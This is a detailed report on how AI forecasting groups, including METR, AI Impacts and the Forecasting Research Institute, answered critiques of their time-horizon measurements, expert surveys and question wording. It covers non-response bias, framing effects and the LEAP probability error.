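# How AI forecasting groups have responded to outside critiques

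## Who makes AI forecasts, and how can their responses to critics be judged?

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how that will affect research, work and the economy. They survey experts, measure how well current systems perform, count the chips and money going into new ones, and build models that extend these trends. Most of the dates they publish are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. Until those dates arrive, much of what anyone can learn about a forecast's quality comes from outsiders' criticisms of its data or reasoning and from how the group responds, if it does.

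The answers matter because influential people read the forecasts. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario that one of these groups published in 2025, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, mentions anecdotes suggesting that a single graph from another group has influenced large investments, though its author had no first-hand knowledge of such decisions.

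### The groups and their critics

AI Impacts is the oldest of the five groups. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, hosts it. It is best known for its large surveys of when machine learning researchers expect various kinds of AI. It has also estimated how much computing hardware would match a human brain, and has searched history for sudden jumps in technology. It writes for AI researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers. It is tiny, with Grace the only researcher on its current staff list.

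Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models (Epoch AI, *Making sense of AI*) and became an organisation in April 2022 (Epoch AI, *2022 impact report*). It keeps public databases on chips, data centres and the computing power used to train AI. It also tests new models, built a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and models AI's effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the European Union's AI Office, the British government, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the group's clients and partners. Epoch makes no policy recommendations.

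METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center. It became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Forecasters know it mainly for the "time horizon", a measure of AI ability explained in the next pages. AI companies give METR access to their models, and it provides technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* for 2026 include reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and written testimony to the US Senate.

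The Forecasting Research Institute, launched in 2022, builds on the work of its chief scientist Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how accurate expert predictions are. It recruits panels of experts and skilled forecasters and publishes their predictions on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk. The institute's *About FRI* also lists conditional policy forecasts, meant to identify the policies most likely to help. The institute has also applied adversarial collaboration to AI, in which people who disagree conduct a joint study to find what would settle their dispute.

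According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024. The group wrote *AI 2027* and maintains a mathematical model that turns assumptions about AI progress into dates. Unlike Epoch, it campaigns for a policy. In July 2026, it proposed that governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

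These groups share people, projects and data. Kokotajlo once contributed to AI Impacts, as did Tegan McCaslin, who was on the core team that the Forecasting Research Institute announced at its launch. METR hired or partnered with Epoch in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark. Most important for what follows, the AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons in its own model, so an error in METR's measurements can affect the project's forecast dates.

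The critics come from varied backgrounds. Some are statistically minded readers who download METR's data and fit their own curves to it. Economists have questioned Epoch's work on fast growth. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because adoption is slow. *Scientific American* ran an article charging that an AI survey exaggerated apocalyptic risks. A pseudonymous writer called titotal criticized the model behind *AI 2027* in detail, and another reader, Peter Johnson, found further problems in it. Criticism also comes from inside the forecasting groups. At METR, the economist Tom Cunningham pointed out to colleagues that most of the longer test tasks lack measured human times, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025.

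### Reading a forecast

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give it as a median, the date they think AI is equally likely to reach that level before or after. A forecaster whose median is 2032 puts half the probability on earlier dates, so they can still think 2028 is a real possibility. For a group, the median is the middle answer, and a few extreme answers barely change it.

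Measurements come with a confidence interval, a range showing how far chance could have thrown the result off. METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means it draws tasks at random from its collection, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. The 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This interval can be very wide. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the method, admitted in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. An interval covers only the kinds of error included in its calculation. METR's accounts for chance in which tasks are in the collection but not, for example, for errors in the estimated length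 of each task.

The doubling time is how long it takes the time horizon of the best models to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A constant doubling time means exponential growth. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the difference soon becomes large. For example, a hypothetical system with a horizon of 4 hours and a constant doubling time of seven months would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work, after about 38 months. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the system would get there in about 30 months, and its horizon would grow without limit as month 70 approached.

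The argument for that last result is that an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point before such an AI arrives. Estimates of how sharply it bends are close to guesswork. Kwa noted that changing one setting for this in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" (AI that a leading lab would keep in preference to all its human programmers) to anywhere between 2028 and 2050. An outside reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four differently shaped growth curves fit METR's data equally well.

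### The time horizon

METR measures difficulty by human time. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates. It calls these measured times human baselines, and the fixed set of tasks its task suite. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which an agent would succeed half the time according to a curve that METR fits to those scores:

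success probability = logistic(β × log₂(h/t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when x is zero. That happens when t equals h, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose an agent has h = 4 hours and β = 0.6 (both numbers are invented). For a 1-hour task, log₂(4/1) = 2, so the formula gives logistic(0.6 × 2) = logistic(1.2), or about 77%. For a 16-hour task, log₂(4/16) = −2, so the formula gives logistic(−1.2), or about 23%.

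| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve yields an 80% horizon. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is about 1.386, and 1.386 divided by 0.6 is 2.31. The task must therefore be 2.31 halvings shorter than 4 hours, which comes to about 48 minutes. The ratio is realistic: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It also depends heavily on the slope. With β at 0.3 the agent would keep its 4-hour horizon at 50%, but its 80% horizon would drop to about 10 minutes. (METR writes the formula without stating the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms the slope of 0.6 becomes 0.87, and the curve is the same.)

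METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore not the model's chance of success on each task. Task length is measured by how long people take, and agents usually finish much faster, so a 4-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for four hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people who are timed start without knowledge of the project, as a new hire would.

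### Five kinds of response

AI forecasting groups answer their critics in quite different ways, so this report uses five terms to distinguish the responses.

- A correction admits an error and fixes it. In March 2026 METR removed a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and some fell by up to 20%, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.
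- A method change alters how the group works without conceding that the old way was wrong. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks in place of the original 170.
- A clarification leaves the work alone and explains what it means. Kwa's note on limitations, which sets out what a time horizon does not measure, is mostly of this kind.
- A rebuttal argues that the critic is wrong. The forecasters behind the *AI 2027* model disagreed with most of titotal's objections in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.
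- No answer means that the group has not replied. On the front page of AI Impacts, the *Scientific American* article appears only as an automatic link, with no comment beside it.

The categories can overlap. The reply to titotal is a rebuttal overall, but it concedes several errors. Silence is the hardest to establish because a group may have replied in a forum thread or a social media post. The bare link on AI Impacts' front page does not prove that nobody there ever answered. It can also be unclear who speaks for a group. A METR employee defended the time-horizon trend in the comments under *How to game the METR plot*, but stressed that the views were personal.

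These labels don't show whether a response is good, since a rebuttal may be right and a correction may fix something trivial while leaving a larger error. A useful test is to suppose that the critic is correct and ask how the forecast would change. Kwa and colleagues argued that errors in their horizon estimates tend to shift all models in the same direction, which makes the slope of the trend more reliable than any single model's estimate. If so, a critic who shows that one model's horizon is too high may be right without changing the doubling time. Cunningham's concern about the longest tasks is more serious, because those tasks mostly affect the estimates for the newest models, and an error there could change the slope of the most recent part of the trend.

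### Did the critic cause the change?

Suppose a critic objects to a forecast in June, a striking new AI model comes out in September, and the group revises its dates in October. The critic or the new model may have persuaded the group, or the group may have planned the revision since spring. The order of events is consistent with all three explanations, and the people involved may not be impartial, since critics like to have had influence and forecasters may prefer to say that they followed the evidence.

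Dates can rule out some explanations for a revised forecast. If a group revised its forecast in July, a model released in September could not have been the reason. A dated changelog is therefore valuable, and METR keeps one for its time horizons. But a changelog mostly shows when a change happened. METR's entry for the correction of 3 March 2026 records a mistake but not who found it.

A change that follows a critique may already have been under way, as with METR's larger task suite. *How to game the METR plot* complained that only 14 of METR's tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 had been advancing. The essay appeared around 19 December 2025, judging by its reference to that day's result for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR released the larger suite six weeks later. But METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, described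 work already under way on longer tasks, which METR said it needed because the best models could complete many of the existing ones. METR credited no outside critic when it released the suite. The essay's author had raised the same points on Twitter beforehand and thanked METR staff for taking them well, so the criticism may have influenced some details. But METR probably decided to build the suite more because the existing tasks had become too easy for the best models than because of the criticism.

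An explicit credit to a critic is better evidence, particularly when it states how much the criticism changed the result. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* promised $100 to anyone who found an error, and payment to anyone who changed its authors' minds on an important forecast. In its reply to titotal, the group reported the combined effect of fixing the problems that titotal and Johnson had identified. In one version of the model, run with the settings of the group's forecaster Eli Lifland, the fixes moved the median date for a "superhuman coder" from August 2027 to November 2029. Because the group isolated the effect of those fixes, new data cannot explain the 27-month shift. The credit covers only that version of the model, and the forecasters' own dates need not have moved as far, since they combine the model's output with their judgement about everything it leaves out.

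## How did AI Impacts answer doubts about who took its surveys?

AI Impacts' large survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asks published AI researchers when advanced AI will arrive and what it will lead to. Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of the two earlier rounds. Headlines in January 2024 reported that round's finding that the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. The median was also at least 5% in 2016 and 2022. Critics doubted that AI researchers in general held this view, because most of those invited never answered.

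### Whom AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts sent its early surveys to researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the previous year's authors and got 738 responses, a 17% response rate. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they gathered about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. They first offered $50 to one twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 to take the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders.

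| Stage of the 2023 survey | People |
|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The 2,778 who answered make up 15% of the working addresses. They all received a question that told them to assume machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. Later each person got one of three differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with medians of 5%, 5% and 10%. (Critics have also disputed the wording, and whether people who write 5% mean it, which the next section covers.)

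### The objections

In early 2024, *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because many came from what he called the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because he thought talk of extinction drew attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people who get less email, and she objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

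The article also raised the issue of AI Impacts' funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced the survey questions.

Other critics focused on the response rate. One, who was sympathetic to worries about AI, argued in an online discussion of the results that researchers who see little danger may never have opened the survey. This would be non-response bias, the error that arises when people who decline a survey would have answered differently from those who take it. With 85% of people not responding, nobody could rule it out, and some leading medical journals will not publish surveys with response rates below 60%. Such bias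 need not exaggerate the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Grace gave *Scientific American* some short replies and published a much longer set in late 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She attributes most of the criticism to "basic misunderstandings", which is fair for some of it.

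### People who started the survey

Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by assigning most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. The other three quarters got one of two related questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped question got answers from 90%. This reply settles the concern that most respondents skipped the extinction question, because random assignment cannot favour the worried over the unworried.

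A related suspicion was that people gave up in annoyance when the survey turned to catastrophe. But 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and Grace worked out the most that the other 5% could have changed. Suppose they were exactly the least worried 5%. Of every 100 people who started, 95 remain. The true median is the 50th person, counting up from the least worried, and that person is now 45th out of 95, or at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. In general, if a share m of people is missing and all of them belong at the bottom, then

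percentile where the true median now sits = (0.5 − m) / (1 − m)

For the later extinction questions, Grace also supposed that the least worried 5% of those who got that far had skipped them. The missing share is then 9.75%, and the formula gives about the 45th percentile. She rounds the two results to 47.5 and 45. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%. For the first question, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, so every answer above the 42nd percentile is at least 5%.

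So drop-outs did not produce the 2023 result. They can't be ruled out as a cause of the 2022 result, because only 73% of respondents finished that survey. In the worst case, where everyone who dropped out would have given a low answer, the true median would be near the 31st percentile of the recorded answers.

The bound also leaves out the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. If all of them would have answered below 5%, including them would have lowered the median to just under 5%. Grace thinks any such effect was small. These people could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

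### People who never opened it

More than 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the survey. With over half the population missing, a worst-case calculation can't narrow down the true median, which could be anything. Among respondents, 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone falls below 5%. For that to happen, researchers who saw at least a 5% risk need only have been about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest.

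That is not a large difference, and other findings would hold even with a larger one. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. For the true share to be half that, researchers with this view would need to have responded at about 2.6 times the rate of the others. The exact 5% figure is therefore much easier to doubt than the finding that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe.

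Grace's main defence is that most people could not have known what they were declining, because the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This matters because people who choose an event for its subject can differ greatly from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked almost the same question, had a median answer in the 40–60% range, though the wording, the date and the kind of people also differed. But the invitation named the survey's authors and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted wide publicity. Dietterich complained that the questions were slanted "as in previous years", so the vague wording did not hide the subject from him at least.

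Grace argues that recognition did not matter much, pointing to 2022, when she sent invitations with different combinations of logos from the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and AI Impacts, or with no logos. Each version had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the email between them. It also measured only how many people responded, so a logo that attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics would have left the rate unchanged. Her better evidence is that the 2016 survey also produced a median of 5%, when few researchers had heard of AI Impacts.

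In 2023 the team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, so Mitchell was right that senior researchers tend not to take part. This made little difference to the result, since 59% of highly cited respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as among everyone else. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%, which puts that group's median just below 5%. Industry and academic researchers had the same median. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates, with a median of 10%, and people from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, which probably lowered the overall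 figure. These comparisons make a large bias from age, employer or region unlikely, but they cannot show whether respondents and non-respondents with the same kind of career hold different opinions.

The most convincing reply is Grace's separate analysis of the 621 respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", so AI safety specialists can't have made up more than a small part of the sample. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that people already very worried about AI produced the headline number. It doesn't address the absence of skeptics who have thought hard about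 the question and refuse to take part, as Dietterich did. It also makes the 5% less impressive as expert judgement, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer.

Grace has a little direct evidence on why people refused. The 2024 invitation included a link where people could say why they did not want to take the survey, and only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace suggests that motives like these might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents were refusers who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the median would stay at 5%. If the share were two in twelve, the median would fall just below 5%, but twelve answers are too few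 to show which share is closer to the truth.

Grace also defends the response rate as normal. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and others got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts ran the survey competently, but not whether the 85% who didn't respond agree with those who did. She also cites the survey's size, but a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance.

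Grace and colleagues' paper cites a 2019 survey by another team, who wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. About 20% took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The lower figure may reflect the year or the sample, but it shows that surveys of this population do not reliably produce a median of 5%. Grace does not discuss the 2019 result in the FAQ.

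### Funders and journals

Grace argues that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, and she says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please donors. She told *Scientific American* that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

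This is a reasonable answer to the charge of distorting results for money. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, so outsiders can recalculate the numbers. The critics' subtler worry was about which questions get asked. Funders may influence that without anyone trying to please them, by supporting groups that already share their interests. Van Erven's complaint about priorities is also about the choice of questions. O'Donovan (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, likewise urges researchers and policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Grace replies that extinction deserves "at least one survey", and half of the 2023 respondents also rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality.

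The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2016 survey in 2018 and the 2022 and 2023 rounds in October 2025, so the complaint that the work could not pass peer review is out of date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had released the later results 21 months earlier in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The preprint's abstract opened with the survey's record size. The journal version discusses bias in its second sentence, but readers still have to reach the limitations section to learn that the response rate was 15%.

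### Changes in practice, and the 2024 round

Most of the FAQ is rebuttal, but AI Impacts did change its methods. It moved from two publication venues to six, at least partly in response to critics. *Scientific American* reported that the team had tried to address the objection that earlier rounds were too small to represent the field. Answers from the new venues closely matched those from the old ones. AI Impacts also usefully added a comparison with non-respondents and a link for refusals, although Grace credits no particular critic with either. She concedes that the team could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. That would test the main remaining doubt more directly than anything AI Impacts has reported so far. She does not address Mitchell's point about the missing ethics conferences.

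AI Impacts appears not to have published the results of the 2024 round. On 30 July 2025, Grace told a forum user who had asked for newer surveys that the results should be out soon (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The FAQ, written some months later, still lists them as "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still relied on the 2023 figures. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. It is unclear whether that survey has any connection with AI Impacts.

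## What happened when critics questioned the wording of expert surveys?

A survey of AI researchers can mislead, even with a perfectly representative sample, if a small change in a question greatly changes the answers. Survey makers in this field call this sensitivity a framing effect, and AI Impacts has found a very large one in every round of results it has published. The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem in November 2025, when readers noticed that it had reported the answers to one question as if it had asked another.

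### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents one of two questions about when AI could replace all human work. Some are asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others are asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both versions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what is adopted.

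An occupation is a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, but respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each milestone reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
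| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. They suggest several possible explanations in their 2024 preprint. Only the task question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who get the occupation question first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated, so they have hard cases in mind when they reach the final question. They may also picture physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or they may forecast adoption despite being instructed not to. The journal version leaves out these last two suggestions.

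In *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a former AI Impacts employee considers the possible explanations and finds none fully satisfying. The disruption theory works only if respondents read the wording very closely and expected a disaster that would set AI back by decades. The adoption theory implies that employers will keep hiring people for more than 50 years to do work that machines do better and more cheaply. The former employee's best guess is that respondents take a "task" to be narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities.

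Another result from 2023 fits this guess. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task within 24 years, but a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Mostly different people answered the two questions, so few individuals may have contradicted themselves, but respondents do not seem to have thought of the hardest tasks when they read "every task". The essay proposes checking this further with existing data. Some respondents saw a few sample tasks before the general question. If those who happened to get harder samples also gave later dates for "every task", the examples must be shaping what people think the phrase covers.

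AI Impacts has been open about the gap. The abstracts of the preprint and the journal version give both dates, and AI Impacts told general readers in January 2024 that the two questions "got very different answers". People who cite the survey are less careful. Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, looked at 20 articles citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the task date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both.

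### From three answers to one curve

Each of these dates also blends two answer formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within certain numbers of years. Each respondent gets one format throughout. Adamczewski lists the median raw answers for 2023:

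| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The typical respondent in the first format gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task within 20 years. In the second format, the typical answer for the same 20 years was 30%. The table also shows the gap between tasks and occupations in the raw data for both formats, so the statistical processing did not create it.

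To turn these answers into a single date, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve defined by two numbers, to each person's three answers. It then averages everyone's curves year by year and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the task question, the average reaches 50% after 17 years with the fixed-probabilities answers and after 34 years with the fixed-years answers. AI Impacts does not know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally.

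Adamczewski questioned each step. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually cannot match a respondent's three answers exactly, and some of the fits were poor. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that matched all three answers exactly, though, the combined forecast barely changed.

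The method of averaging the curves matters more. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone by 2050 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski preferred the median, though he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. He also pooled the task and occupation answers with equal weight, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 2048 and 2103 figures than the single year 2073.

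His most useful change was to show how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. AI Impacts' earlier charts had a narrow band around the average. The band showed how precisely the survey had measured that average, but a casual reader could have mistaken it for agreement among respondents.

The pooled date is harder to defend. If respondents understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently, 2073 combines answers to two different questions. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already blends the two answer formats, and that readers who are given two dates will pick the one they like. His count of citations supports the second point. But the later date may not deserve equal weight. Under AI Impacts' method, the occupation curve reaches 80% only in 2843, although half the respondents gave no answers about anything more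 than 50 years away. The method also assumes that everyone expects full automation eventually. The former employee interprets 2116 as "maybe never", which seems fairer than any exact year.

AI Impacts published the reanalysis on its own website and recommended it to readers in a December 2024 post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Adamczewski wrote that the group planned to use his code for later surveys. The journal article that came out ten months later still fitted gamma curves, took the mean and reported tasks and occupations separately, so the group's main published results do not yet use the new method.

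### Does 5% mean 5%?

Another objection concerns the survey's best-known number, the median 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. People who rarely work with probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely", and their real estimate might be thousands of times smaller.

In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. In another format, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The median in that format was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

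In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and those can't all be mistaken attempts to express tiny numbers. She adds that, to her knowledge, only one study has found the effect, and that the new format may not produce better answers than the old one. She would also expect people who have thought a lot about advanced AI to give lower numbers if having other rare events in mind sharply reduced estimates, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

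Her first argument assumes that people have a definite tiny number in mind and round it. It misses the most troubling possibility the study raises, which is that people may have no definite number in mind and may form one in response to the format. The public's median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, so people can arrive at 5% in one format and almost nothing in another.

Her point about the larger answers is better, and she is right that the low numbers are not necessarily correct. The study changed the format and added examples at the same time, and a reader who has just seen "1 in 300,000" may feel that extinction should be even rarer. The comparison with people who have thought about the subject helps less than it seems to, because those people may have started thinking about it out of worry about AI, and because they also answered in percentages.

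The 5% figure is roughly the same across AI Impacts' differently worded extinction questions, but all of them asked for a percentage. Giving a random group of researchers the 1-in-X format would test the objection directly, ideally with and without the lightning example. AI Impacts already splits its sample this way for questions about dates, but Grace does not report trying it for extinction.

### The question LEAP asked

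The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), came out on 10 November and covered three rounds, on which the experts spent a median of 44 minutes each.

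One survey question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute announced that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than the chance of rapid progress.

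In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) used a volcano example to distinguish the share of experts who will say an event has happened from the probability that it will happen. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted again. Eruptions are hard to miss, so nearly all volcanologists will agree on whether one has happened. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore answer about 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about 0%.

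AI progress is harder to judge than an eruption, so the panel may well split. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it did not. Then

expected share choosing "rapid" = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose an expert believes that p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%. The expected share is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. This is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error, and it is well above the expert's own 23%.

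If everyone held those views about the panel, the published average of 23% would mean they saw a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they thought a was 95% and b was 5%, it would mean a 20% chance. The institute did not ask about a or b, so nobody can calculate p from the average. Some panelists probably ignored the distinction and gave their own probability of rapid progress. Titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, reported that one superforecaster admitted doing so.

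On 17 November, Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, accepted a smaller criticism from Bouchard and promised to say that the numbers concerned which scenario "best matches" reality. Murphy still defended calling them probabilities, though he noted that staff comments were not official positions. Bouchard explained the full problem on 20 November, and titotal raised it with the institute. By 2 December, the institute had rewritten both the report and its announcement to correct the error. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Titotal published a detailed explanation of the problem on 6 December.

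The critics clearly caused this correction. Without any new data, the institute gave up a position that one of its authors had defended two weeks earlier. But the new wording could not fix the answers already given, because it is still unclear which question each panelist had in mind.

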